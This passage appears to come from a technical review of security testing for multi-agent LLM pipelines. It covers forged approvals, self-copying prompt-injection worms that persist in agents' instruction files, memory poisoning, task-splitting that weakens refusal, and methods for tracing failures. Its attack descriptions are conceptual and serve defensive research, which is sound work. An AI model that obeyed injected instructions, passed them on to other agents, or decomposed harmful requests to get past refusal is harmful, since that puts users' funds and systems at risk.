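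In the main test, the policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so the 0% rate of unsafe actions shows only that the software enforced a correct policy. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and again recorded no unsafe actions. However, the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A real company's policy would probably have gaps.

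The forged document never caused an unsafe action, even without authorisation, so this attack can't show whether authorisation helps. It did cause another kind of harm, because the Validator blocked about half of the legitimate tasks as suspicious. A tester who counted only unsafe actions would have recorded the attack as harmless. The lower rate of blocked tasks with authorisation is not evidence of a benefit, because authorisation acts only after the Validator has approved a task, and the confidence intervals overlap.

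To reduce the blocking, the researchers added an Observer, a model that removes false claims of approval before the Validator reads the text. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. But the Validator then approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and authorisation stopped all three. Safin and colleagues think the crude forgery had made the Validator reject tasks indiscriminately. They warn that a more plausible forgery might get past both models.

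They also tested each part of the authorisation layer separately against the replaced Validator, with one seed and 60 runs per condition. The signed token alone worked no better than no protection, because the attacker had the signing key. The policy check alone worked as well as both parts together. Signed tokens could stop an attacker without the key, but they didn't test this. In the invoice pipeline, a compromised Checker could likewise put a genuine signature on a false approval.

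### Worms that copy themselves

The invoice pipeline has few agents, so an attack soon runs out of targets. In a large network, an attack can keep spreading if each affected agent passes it on. In 2025, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated teams in which an attacker had compromised one agent, and observed malicious instructions crossing several handoffs.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack, also known as ClawWorm, on the assistant framework OpenClaw. Each OpenClaw agent loads a set of instruction files at the start of every session. The attack gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into one of these files. Those instructions then run in every new session and tell the agent to pass them on to other agents in shared chats.

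The instructions reached the next agent through a link to a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace or a direct message. Each route could carry one of three harmful commands, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further orders from the attacker. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, or 2,250 trials in all. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the instructions, ran the command after a restart and passed the instructions on during a routine exchange.

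| Model | Stored | Ran after restart | Passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The overall success rate was 63% with up to three attempts per trial, and the average for first attempts alone was 46%. Add-ons worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

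Kimi K2.5 passed the instructions on more often than it ran the command. Zhang and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for agents that spread the attack without running it. A test that checked only for damage on each computer would miss them.

In the tests of defences, four of the models had average rates of 79% for storage, 71% for execution and 76% for transmission. When the researchers restricted which programs the agents could run, execution fell to zero, but the agents still stored the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. The overall success rate also fell to zero because success required all three steps, even though the worm was spreading almost as well as before.

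Even the zero for execution may not be reliable. The researchers describe one command in the attack as fetching its orders without the tool that runs programs, so disabling that tool wouldn't stop it. But the version in the defence test did use the tool, so a version that matched the description might still have worked.

A sandbox stopped all three steps by making the agents work in a temporary copy of the file system, so their changes to the instruction files disappeared when the session ended. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents could still do their ordinary work in the sandbox. Among configuration files on GitHub, they found 36 backups and 14 active deployments, and none enabled the sandbox or restricted commands. People who publish such files may not be typical users, but it isn't safe to assume that a deployment uses the sandbox.

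In a separate test, the researchers followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that spread through add-ons averaged 4.8 hops, compared with 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. The add-on chains could have gone further without the five-hop limit. An add-on or a web page delivers the same text each time, but in direct messages each agent rewrote the instructions. An order from a coordinator might become a peer's suggestion, which the next agent was less likely to follow.

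The worm also worked on a second framework, Hermes Agent, after the researchers adapted it to get past a security scanner. With MiniMax M2.5, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw. Hermes loads the full text of an add-on only when an agent needs it, which delayed or prevented some attacks.

### From low privileges to high ones

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (May 2026) studied spread between agents with different privileges in three open-source frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still dealing with the flaws. They first used a program to search the source code for stored material that an agent can change and that the framework later puts into a model's prompt. The program found 31 such places, including memory files and lists of scheduled tasks. This count measures what an attack could reach, since the researchers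 had not yet tried to use these routes.

The researchers then completed a chain of three infections on each framework and another across frameworks. After the first message, scheduled tasks triggered the spread without human help. They also showed privilege propagation directly. An infected agent limited to files and messages wrote to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's commands.

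These demonstrations are weak evidence of how often the attacks succeed, because most of the results are ticks in tables that don't give the number of runs. The attack worked in 100% of cases with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both models are old. Zha and Wang suggest that a whole network of agents could be compromised within minutes if scheduled tasks run often enough, but they didn't report measured times, and their longest chain had three hops.

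Their test of permissions on one framework is more informative. An infected agent without permission to send messages kept the instructions but couldn't spread them, while one without permission to write files could spread them but not store them. Preventing both storage and spread required removing both permissions, which would also prevent much useful work. A tester should repeat the measurements with each permission removed, since a single success rate wouldn't show which effect had disappeared.

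Mixing agents with different privileges can also lead testers to underestimate spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes agents that can only carry an attack, such as those that only draft text, from agents with tools that can do damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected agent infects an average of 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind. A tester who studied either kind alone would expect the attack to die out, because each infection causes only 0.5 new ones. In the mixed network, each infection causes 1.1 new ones, so the attack grows.

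In Matsuoka's own calculation, which also uses invented inputs, the mixed network has a growth factor of 1.092. Isolating agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381. The calculation shows how such a network could behave, but it doesn't estimate the risk in any real one.

### Effects that come later

Zha and Wang describe a persistent attack in which an agent stores the attacker's text, a model later reads it, and the model then takes a harmful action. A tester can record the time of each event. In the invoice pipeline, the Reader might write the false account on Monday, the Checker might read it when the supplier's next invoice arrives three weeks later, and the Payer might transfer the money the following day. A tester who stopped on Monday would find the false account but would not observe any loss.

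Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*, a news report from October 2026, describes such a delay in an experiment with 80 agents. The agents kept memories and ran for 16 days in eight simulated worlds, with ten agents in each. None of the worlds withstood all three kinds of attack: malicious instructions, false information and access to other agents' private memories. In one case, agents returned to a malicious address from memory about 46 hours later. The report doesn't say whether that visit did any damage or how often such delays occurred.

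A researcher's article in Homeland Security Newswire, *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, supports longer tests with evidence from a larger set of simulations. He and a colleague examined 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Some made gradual changes, and others waited for a trigger. Both kinds could look normal at each step and have visible effects only in later interactions.

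In AgentWorm, the researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials. The malicious instructions were still in the file after the fifth restart in every trial. The agents ran the command again after 78 to 90% of restarts on average, depending on how the infection had arrived. Ordinary restarts therefore don't remove the attack, but five are too few to support the claim that it lasts indefinitely.

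*Bad Memory* (2026) found that attack success and persistence varied substantially between systems, models and attackers' goals, so a company has to measure persistence on its own pipeline. It can save time by moving the test copy's clock forward and triggering the scheduled tasks, as long as the stored entries and their expiry dates behave as they would over real weeks.

### Recovery

Deleting the original email may leave the attack in place. Matsuoka notes that removing a message doesn't remove a rule already in memory, and replacing a model doesn't remove a malicious add-on. Restoring a backup can bring the attack back if the backup contains the same rule. For the invoice pipeline, the company would have to correct the notebook, cancel approvals based on the false account, and find a backup from before the email arrived. Searching every store for the account number would help, but the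 wording of the direct messages in AgentWorm changed as they spread, so a search for exact text could miss reworded instructions.

The tester can let the company's staff do their usual clean-up and then run the pipeline on ordinary work. Each run should include an invoice from the affected supplier, since other invoices might never cause the pipeline to retrieve the false entry. If 30 such runs produce no payment to the attacker, the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate of further payments is still about 10% per run. The tester should report how long the pipeline took to return to normal separately from how much money was recovered, because correcting the notebook doesn't reverse payments already made.

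In a network where agents can infect one another again, cleaning one agent is not enough. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread of AgentWorm among 40,000 agents, about the number of active OpenClaw installations, using a standard model of infections without immunity. In this model, the share of agents that remain infected in the long run is:

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + k × s)

Here γ is the share of infected agents that people clean in each cycle of contacts, k is the number of agents that each one contacts, and s is the attack's success rate. If the result is negative, the infection dies out. With five contacts per cycle, the researchers calculated these long-run shares:

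| Share cleaned per cycle | MiniMax M2.5 (s = 0.84) | Kimi K2.5 (s = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% infected | 95% infected |
| 50% | 58% infected | 37% infected |

Clean-up alone can contain the worm according to Zhang and colleagues' formula, although they conclude that it can't. The infection dies out once the clean-up rate γ reaches k × s / (1 + k × s), which is 81% per cycle for MiniMax M2.5 and 67% for Kimi K2.5. A separate objection is that cleaning that many agents so quickly may be impractical.

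The choice of s also matters. Zhang and colleagues used the rate at which all three steps succeeded, which excludes agents that pass on the instructions without running the command. For Kimi K2.5, using the 55% transmission rate instead would raise the required clean-up from 67% to 73%. Other assumptions probably make the projection too pessimistic. In real chats, the malicious message competes with other messages, and a person may notice an agent changing its own instructions. The projection also assumes that a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before, so it leaves out any protection the clean-up adds.

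## How pipeline results differ from single-model results

When a pipeline sends money to a thief, a single agent with the same mailbox and bank access might have done so too. To find out whether the connections between agents contributed, a tester has to change how the agents share the work and keep everything else the same.

### Four ways a failure can depend on interaction

Yang and colleagues' four roles differ in what happens without the interaction. An inherited failure occurs about as often with one agent as with several. An amplified failure can occur with one agent, but the connections make it more likely or more harmful, for instance by letting it last longer or reach greater privileges. A failure created by combination occurs only when several agents or steps are combined. A structurally multi-agent failure concerns a property that exists only among several agents, such as the independence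 of two votes.

| Role of interaction | Example in the invoice pipeline | Comparison | Result that would show it (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A poisoned email leads to a payment | One agent with the same model, tools and mailbox | The single agent pays in 17 of 100 runs, the pipeline in 18 |
| Amplified | The same email | The same single agent | The single agent pays in 5 of 100 runs, the pipeline in 18 |
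| Created by combination | A tampered Checker approves any invoice with a certain suffix | The hidden instruction alone, the suffix alone, both and neither | False approvals occur only with both |
| Structurally multi-agent | Two Checkers coordinate their votes through comments | Both Checkers, with and without access to each other's comments | They approve the same false invoices more often when they can read the comments |

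The comparison with a single agent works for the poisoned email because the protected property, that money goes only to approved accounts, still applies to one agent. It doesn't work for the two Checkers because the property there is their independence from each other, which requires both of them. The tester has to keep both Checkers and change how they communicate.

The comparison for the tampered Checker shows that the attack needs both halves, but does not show that it needs several agents. A single tampered agent might react to the suffix in the same way. To test for that, the tester would also have to give both halves to one agent.

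Yang and colleagues note that interaction between agents can also reduce risk, but none of the four names describes a failure that becomes rarer as agents are added.

### The same harmful requests with one agent and with several

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared a standalone agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements. The attacker was a malicious user who typed a harmful request. The requests came from three existing single-agent benchmarks: 100 web browser tasks (BrowserART), 160 requests for harmful code (RedCode-Gen) and 44 desktop computer tasks (OS-Harm). The researchers kept the tasks and scoring rules the same and changed only the agents' roles, tools, connections and memory.

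Each run had one of four outcomes: the system refused during planning, it refused after an agent had delegated work, it took at least one harmful action without finishing the task, or it completed the task.

Seven of the 13 configurations differ only in how they divide the work. The simplest have an orchestrator and one executor. The orchestrator hands over a rough plan, a detailed plan, or one action at a time, in which case it decides what to do next after each action. In the others, the orchestrator divides the work among two, three or four specialists with different tools. With four specialists in the browser, one opens pages, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one clicks. These are the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed:

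| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| One executor, rough plan | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 3% | 25% | 2% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| Four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |

The increase from 10% to 31% or 38% in the browser is far too large to be chance. The decrease from 10% to 3% is a difference of only seven tasks, so it could be chance. On the desktop, 5% and 9% correspond to two and four tasks.

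The browser specialists also did slightly better than the standalone agent on 42 harmless tasks, completing 95 to 98% of them against 93%, so a company that tested only harmless tasks would have preferred the more dangerous arrangement. But the code specialists completed fewer harmless tasks than the standalone agent (38 to 48%, against 58%) and more harmful ones. On the desktop, GPT-4o completed at most 2% of harmless tasks in any arrangement, so the low rates of harm there may partly reflect a lack of ability.

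Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, also tested GPT-4o with harmful requests, but their multi-agent systems completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent in 12 of 19 comparisons and more in seven. They tested five ready-made architectures, three with an orchestrator and two without, on four benchmarks: RedCode (running harmful code), Agent Security Bench (obeying a malicious instruction added to a harmless request), SafeArena (misusing copies of real websites) and AgentHarm (misusing tools).

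| System | Harmful code | Added instruction | Websites | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 63% | 82% | 46% | 57% |
| Magentic-One, with orchestrator | 84% | 93% | 34% | 29% |
| LangGraph, with orchestrator | 53% | 76% | 17% | 19% |
| OpenAI Agents, with orchestrator | 70% | 71% | No result | 21% |
| Swarm, no orchestrator | 73% | 99% | 16% | 66% |
| LangGraph, no orchestrator | 25% | 84% | 18% | 28% |

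The 21% figure for OpenAI Agents must be wrong, because the four outcomes for that system and benchmark add up to 113%. The true figure is probably lower, which would not change the count.

Arora and colleagues emphasise the increases, such as the one for Magentic-One on harmful code, and conclude that an orchestrator doesn't make a system inherently safer. Their results support this, but they are equally good evidence that several agents are not generally more dangerous than one.

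The results disagree most clearly on web tasks. Hagag and colleagues' specialists completed about three times as many harmful tasks as a standalone agent, while all four of Arora and colleagues' multi-agent systems completed fewer than a single agent. GPT-4o alone refused 76% of the browser tasks in Hagag and colleagues' test but only 20% of the website tasks in Arora and colleagues', so a pipeline had much more room to refuse more than the single agent in Arora and colleagues' test. The ready-made systems also differ from a single agent in their prompts and planning methods, as well as in the number of agents.

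The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. On harmful code, LangGraph with an orchestrator completed fewer tasks than the single agent, but it took at least one harmful action in 88% of cases, compared with 72% for the single agent. It appeared safer by completion rate partly because it failed to finish tasks.

### Why splitting work can weaken refusal

An agent that receives only an order to click a button can't tell what the click is for. Hagag and colleagues think that specialist agents often lack the context they need to refuse, while the orchestrator divides the task without judging whether it is safe. Ahad and colleagues' splitting attacks exploit the same weakness.

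Missing context explains only part of the browser results, because the orchestrator still receives the whole request. GPT-4o refused 75% of the browser tasks during planning when it worked alone, but only 45% as the orchestrator of four specialists. As the orchestrator of one executor that took one action at a time, it refused 82%. Its role or instructions therefore seem to have affected how likely it was to refuse.

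On code tasks with four specialists, refusals during planning fell from 84% to 26%, but the other agents made up for some of that drop, as refusals after delegation rose from 3% to 32%. Harmful code is probably easier to recognise in isolation than a harmful click.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested the effect of splitting more directly. The user's request is harmless in all 300 of their desktop tasks, and the danger comes from what is on the screen or from carrying out the request. For example, a user asks the agent to deal with an email that turns out to be fake, with a malicious program attached. The researchers counted a task as a failure if the system did something harmful in at least one of three runs.

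Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone. The rate was 92.7% in CoAct-1, a framework in which GPT-5 split the tasks and Claude operated the screen. CoAct-1 also added a second model, but the rate was still about 91% when Claude filled both roles. A more serious problem with the comparison is that Claude could take 15 steps alone and up to 25 in CoAct-1, so the pipeline had more steps in which to reach a harmful action.

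A follow-up experiment largely avoids this problem by testing Claude alone. Ding and colleagues selected 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused at the first step on its own, but that CoAct-1 had not refused in any of its three runs. They then gave Claude three versions of each task:

| What Claude received | Tasks with a harmful result |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | 12 of 43 (28%) |
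| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined into one text | 34 of 43 (79%) |
| A request that Claude reconstructed from the subtasks | 37 of 43 (86%) |

In the second version, Claude saw all the subtasks together, so splitting them among agents doesn't explain why it failed. The orchestrator's rewriting had removed something that helped Claude recognise the danger, and Claude couldn't recover it from the subtasks. For example, the orchestrator might have turned a request to deal with an email into instructions to download an attachment and run it. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting can weaken refusal, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected tasks on which the pipeline had already failed.

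The orchestrator also refused more tasks when it delegated larger subtasks. On 80 tasks, Ding and colleagues allowed 20 steps in total and varied how many the screen operator could take before returning to the orchestrator. The orchestrator refused 5 tasks when it delegated two or five steps at a time, 7 with ten steps and 15 with all twenty. The researchers think a larger subtask forces the orchestrator to write out more of the plan, including the dangerous part. Even with the largest subtasks, at least 63 of the 80 tasks drew no refusal from either agent.

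Arora and colleagues also blame small subtasks. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator assigns one action at a time, completed twice as many harmful website tasks as LangGraph with an orchestrator, which assigns larger subtasks. But Magentic-One also writes its plan in a separate phase, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of subtask size. Hagag and colleagues found that assigning one action at a time gave GPT-4o its lowest rate of completed harm in the browser, but one of its higher rates on code. In that arrangement, the orchestrator reevaluates the task after every action, which may offset the executor's lack of context.

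A refusal doesn't always stop a pipeline, as in the AutoGen run that Triedman and colleagues described. Arora and colleagues found that Magentic-One had no instruction to halt when its planner refused to write a plan, so it called the next agent anyway. On the tool benchmark, Magentic-One's planner stopped 3% of the tasks and later agents stopped 52%. With GPT-4o, LangGraph's planner stopped 79% of the same tasks. With the smaller model Qwen3 30B, it stopped 43% and later agents stopped 38%. Testing one model's refusals therefore doesn't show which agent in a pipeline will refuse, or whether the other agents will continue anyway.

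### Connections and shared memory

Hagag and colleagues also arranged four specialists in a star around an orchestrator, in a chain, and in a mesh where they delegate to one another freely. GPT-4o completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Star | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh | 7% | 21% | 14% |

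The star was more dangerous than the chain on browser tasks but much safer on code tasks. Both differences are probably too large to be chance, so a tester can't assume that a ranking from one kind of task holds for another. The code chain ran from design to coding, review and testing, and the researchers suggest that a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the coder. In the mesh, every agent could see the user's goal, which may explain why the mesh refused 78% of the browser tasks during planning.

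The star has an orchestrator and four specialists, while the chain and the mesh have only four specialists. The differences in these comparisons could therefore come from removing the orchestrator, letting more agents see the goal, or changing the connections between agents.

The effects of memory were smaller. The researchers compared agents that kept their memory private with agents that could also see their own earlier reasoning or the full history of every agent's work. On code tasks, a shared history raised GPT-4o's rate of completed harm from 18% to 24% in the star topology but lowered it from 21% to 15% in the mesh. On browser tasks, the rates rose by only one or two percentage points. On desktop tasks, the rate in the mesh rose from 14% to 18%, or two more tasks.

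The scoring isn't reliable enough to give such small changes much weight. Language models scored the runs, and the researchers corrected the mistakes found in a further check by a model and by people. They then examined 10% of the remaining records and disagreed with the score in 7% of those. They corrected these too, but similar mistakes probably remain in the 90% they didn't examine.

### Does the model or the architecture decide?

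Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five other models. The table shows the shares of harmful tasks that each model completed:

| Model | Standalone | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% |

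The three models that completed the fewest harmful tasks on their own completed about as few when they worked with specialists. Hagag and colleagues conclude that strong safety training can largely prevent the effects of splitting tasks among agents.

They also conclude that multi-agent systems are more vulnerable in most configurations. This is true of GPT-4o, which completed a larger share of the harmful tasks in a multi-agent system than alone in 27 of 36 combinations of arrangement and environment. But GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, did so in only 12 of the 36, and completed the same share in 20 and a smaller share in four.

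Counting only completed tasks makes GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. In the browser, when GPT-5.4 gave one executor a detailed plan, the pipeline completed only 3% of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in 28% of them, compared with 3% when GPT-5.4 worked alone. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 11% of harmful tasks alone and 16% with one executor, a difference of two tasks.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*: the architecture determines whether an attack succeeds, and the model hardly matters. They built a pipeline of ten agents in five layers and ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. An orchestrator passes the task to a planner. An analyst, a coder and two researchers then work in parallel, a reviewer and a critic examine the results, and a summariser and a validator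 produce the final answer.

| Attack | Success across the three models |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in retrieved content | 61–72% |
| False plans and reviews that the orchestrator accepts without checking | 79–83% |
| A false signal that the work is finished | 81–86% |
| An attacker's agent in place of a legitimate one | 76–78% |

Bappy and colleagues argue that a pipeline's architecture affects attack success more than the choice of model does. They report that success rates varied by at most 7 percentage points between models, but by 25 points between attacks. However, their own figures for hidden instructions vary by 11 points between models, and they call that attack the most effective although it has the lowest success rates.

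The experiment tested only one pipeline architecture, so it can't show how a different one would have responded. The gap in success rates between attacks doesn't measure the effect of architecture either, because each attack had its own condition for success. A hidden instruction had to pass at least two handoffs without any agent flagging it, while the false signal succeeded if the pipeline followed less than half of its plan.

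They also offer a mathematical argument. For a given attack, let B(m, e) be 1 if message m on connection e meets a security condition, such as keeping outside text separate from instructions, and 0 if it doesn't. The attack's chance of success is then

S = P(B(m, e) = 0).

Replacing the model can change S, because the model writes the messages and so affects how likely they are to break the condition. For example, an agent that ignores a hidden instruction sends a different message from one that obeys it. Bappy and colleagues infer that replacing the model can't change S, because the right-hand side has no term for the model.

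The experiment supports the narrower claim that three fairly recent models were similarly vulnerable in a pipeline with no reliable checks between agents. This is compatible with the large differences between models in Hagag and colleagues' tests. In those tests, the user openly asked for something harmful, which safety training had taught some models to refuse, whereas a false report that the work is finished contains nothing obviously harmful.

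### The sceptical case

Many published multi-agent failures may be ordinary single-agent failures in a larger system, like the eight cases in *Agents of Chaos* that needed only one agent. Researchers have rarely checked. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found 21 in which the failure could have been inherited or amplified, so a comparison with a single agent was possible. Only six of the 21 made that comparison. The other 15 attacked a multi-agent system, or compared several, without testing a single agent.

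Some failures have no meaningful single-agent counterpart. To study these, the researchers would need to keep several agents and vary the relation between them, for example by removing a connection. Of the 36 evaluations that needed such a comparison, 12 made one. The two groups overlap, so their totals add up to more than 44.

Without a test of the single model on the same tasks, it is unknown whether a failure came from the pipeline or was inherited from the model. Where researchers did make this comparison, the results give some support to the sceptical view that pipeline failures are inherited. In Ding and colleagues' test, Claude alone failed at least once on 219 of the 300 tasks, and the pipeline with GPT-5 failed on 278. Claude alone must therefore have failed on at least 197 (219 + 278 − 300) of the tasks where the pipeline failed, or about 71% of them. The open models in the same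 study failed alone on about 90% or more of the tasks, which left little room for a pipeline to raise the failure rate.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for GPT-4o in the browser. It completed 10 of the 100 harmful tasks alone and 31 with four specialists, so at least 21 of those 31 were tasks it had not completed alone. Some of these may reflect chance variation between runs, but the increase is too large for chance to explain.

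Bappy and colleagues' study also supports the sceptic. Before building their attacks, they searched 147 records of ordinary runs for the underlying weaknesses. In one, which they attribute to missing identity checks between agents, a system repeated a failed tool call without verifying that the same component had answered. They found this in 84% of the programming records and 44% of the others. The programming records came from a single-agent system, so the weakness can't be specific to pipelines.

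The sceptical case doesn't justify testing only single agents. A tester could not have predicted from GPT-4o's 10% in the browser that the result would be 3% in one arrangement and 38% in another. Inherited failures can also still lose a company money.

### Which differences are established

| Claimed difference | Standing | What a better test would need |
|---|---|---|
| A model can refuse less often in a pipeline than alone | Established for some models and tasks | Current models, with equal step limits |
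| Rewriting a request as subtasks can weaken refusal | Established on selected tasks | A random sample of tasks, to measure how often |
| Pipelines are generally more vulnerable than single agents | Not established, since the studies disagree | The same tasks and single agent in several frameworks |
| One arrangement is safest for all kinds of work | Contradicted by the browser and code results | Separate tests for each kind of work |
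| Shared memory makes pipelines safer or more dangerous | Not established | More runs and more reliable scoring |
| The architecture matters more than the model | Not established | Several architectures and several models under the same attack |

Most of the direct comparisons involve a malicious user, and Hagag and colleagues explicitly exclude indirect prompt injection. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence about an outsider who emails the Reader. Malla and Siby compared teams with single agents under an outside attack, and whether the team or the single agent leaked more depended on the model. To make this comparison for the invoice pipeline, the tester could give one agent the mailbox, the order records and the test bank, and send it the same poisoned emails under the same step limit.

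## Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose a test of the invoice pipeline has just sent 4,800 euros to the attacker's account. To choose a fix, the tester has to find out which handoff, memory entry or permission made the payment possible. The log contains these events (the run and its figures are illustrative):

1. The Reader opens the poisoned email.
2. The Reader writes a note in the notebook with the attacker's account, marked as confirmed.
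3. The Planner assigns the invoice to the Checker.
4. The Checker reads the note. It also reads an older entry, in which an employee mentioned that this supplier was planning to change banks.
5. The Checker approves the invoice.
6. The Payer calls the payment tool, and the test bank completes the transfer.

The Payer made the transfer with a valid approval, so blaming the last agent would lead to the wrong fix. Asking a language model to read the log and name the responsible step is quick but unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, was about 14%. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but their answers would still rest on guesses about what would have happened if a step had gone differently.

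### The provenance graph

A provenance graph is a map of how the events in a run depended on one another. Its nodes are inputs, messages, memory operations, decisions and tool calls. A data edge means that content passed from one event to another, a control edge that one event triggered or permitted another, and a delegation edge that one agent gave another a task or some authority. Yang and colleagues recommend starting the path at the first event the attacker influenced and ending it at the verified harm. For the invoice run, the main edges are:

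| From | To | Kind | What passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reader's note | Data | The account number |
| Planner's task | Checker's review | Delegation | The job of checking the invoice |
| Reader's note | Checker's approval | Data | The account, marked as confirmed |
| Older entry | Checker's approval | Data | The planned change of bank |
| Checker's approval | Transfer | Control | Permission to pay |
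| Reader's note | Transfer | Data | The account number |

The last two rows show that the permission to pay and the account number reached the Payer from different places. A tester can find such splits by drawing a separate data edge for each argument of a tool call, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does. *Agent-Sentry* also counts the consecutive untrusted sources a value has passed through, and treats two or more as a sign of a disguised injection. The count depends on how the tester labels the sources, so a tester who labeled the notebook as trusted because only agents write to it would probably miss this attack.

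The edges also differ in reliability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes edges that software logs directly, edges that a person or model infers afterwards, and edges that are based on the agent's own account. Software can log that the Checker read the older entry, but a person or model has to infer whether the entry affected its decision. The Checker's own claim that it relied on the entry would be the weakest evidence of the three, because a model's stated reasons may not match what influenced its output.

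### Agent-BOM

Of the 20 evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit that recorded complete runs, only one reported an explicit graph of dependencies. That was Agent-BOM, which Li, Zhang and colleagues published in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (May 2026). The name refers to a bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a piece of software. Agent-BOM combines such an inventory, covering models, instructions, tools and long-term memory, with a second layer for what happens during a run, such as inputs, goals, decisions and actions. Edges connect the two layers, for example when a decision draws on a memory entry. Labels on the nodes and edges record details such as the source of a text, whether the system authenticated a message and whether a user confirmed an action.

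An audit has four stages, which would look like this for the invoice run:

1. Find a suspicious event. The tester starts from the transfer to an unapproved account.
2. Trace backward. The account number leads to the Reader's note and then to the email.
3. Trace forward. The tester follows the note to every other decision that used it, in case it affected more than one payment.
4. Apply a rule. Content from an untrusted source led to a payment that nobody with the necessary authority had confirmed, so the tester records a violation.

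Li and colleagues tried the method in four scenarios on OpenClaw running GPT-5. In one, an attacker disguised a command to delete files as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its workspace. The audit connected the two sessions because the same command appeared in the memory entry and in the tool call. In another scenario, the attacker altered a task on its way from a planner to one of two other agents, and the audit compared the planner's original goal with the message that arrived.

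In that scenario, the log had already marked the altered message as failing its integrity check. The Reader's false note would pass such a check because the Reader wrote it, so the tester would have to compare the note with the email. The researchers built all four scenarios around the same risk categories as their rules and report no error rates, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often.

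*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several tracing methods on logs of 100 successful indirect injections against single agents. Agent-BOM recognised 52 of them as injections and found the exact log entry where the malicious text came in for 43. The group's own tool, also called AgentTracer, found the entry for 94, and Codex, a general-purpose agent that read the logs directly, found it for 70. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival methods from their published descriptions, possibly including Agent-BOM, so Agent-BOM's score may be too low.

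A plausible explanation for the weakness of graph methods is that one malicious instruction can cause several tool calls that exchange no data, such as adding a login key and then clearing the agent's memory. A graph of data flows won't connect these calls. AgentTracer fills the gaps with the agent's recorded reasoning, which seems to help in finding the attack's route, although that reasoning is only the agent's own account.

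### Replaying the run with one change

The Checker read both the note and the older entry before it approved the invoice, and the graph contains an edge from each. But even a complete graph can't show whether the Checker would have approved the invoice if one of them had been missing. To find out, the tester needs counterfactual runs, which repeat the test with one element removed or replaced.

Suppose the tester saves the state of the pipeline just before the Checker reads the notebook, and restarts it 100 times for each change:

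| Change | Runs in which the attacker gets the money |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Delete the Reader's note | 0 |
| Keep the note but remove the word "confirmed" | 5 |
| Delete the older entry about the change of bank | 33 |
| Make the payment tool reject accounts missing from the supplier register | 0 |

The first row is an essential baseline because the pipeline doesn't always make the same choice. The attack succeeded in the original run, but the same starting point leads to a payment only about a third of the time. Deleting the note inevitably stops every payment, because the attacker's account number appears nowhere else. Removing one word is more informative because payments fall from 36 to 5 even though the number is still there. The Checker was therefore relying on the Reader's claim that someone had confirmed the account. The older entry made little or no difference, with a 95% confidence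 interval for its effect running from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 16.

The theft needed both the Reader's note and a payment tool that would pay any account, and the false confirmation made it much more likely. From the replays, the company can learn which changes stop the payments and which only make them rarer, but not which of the three factors to call the cause.

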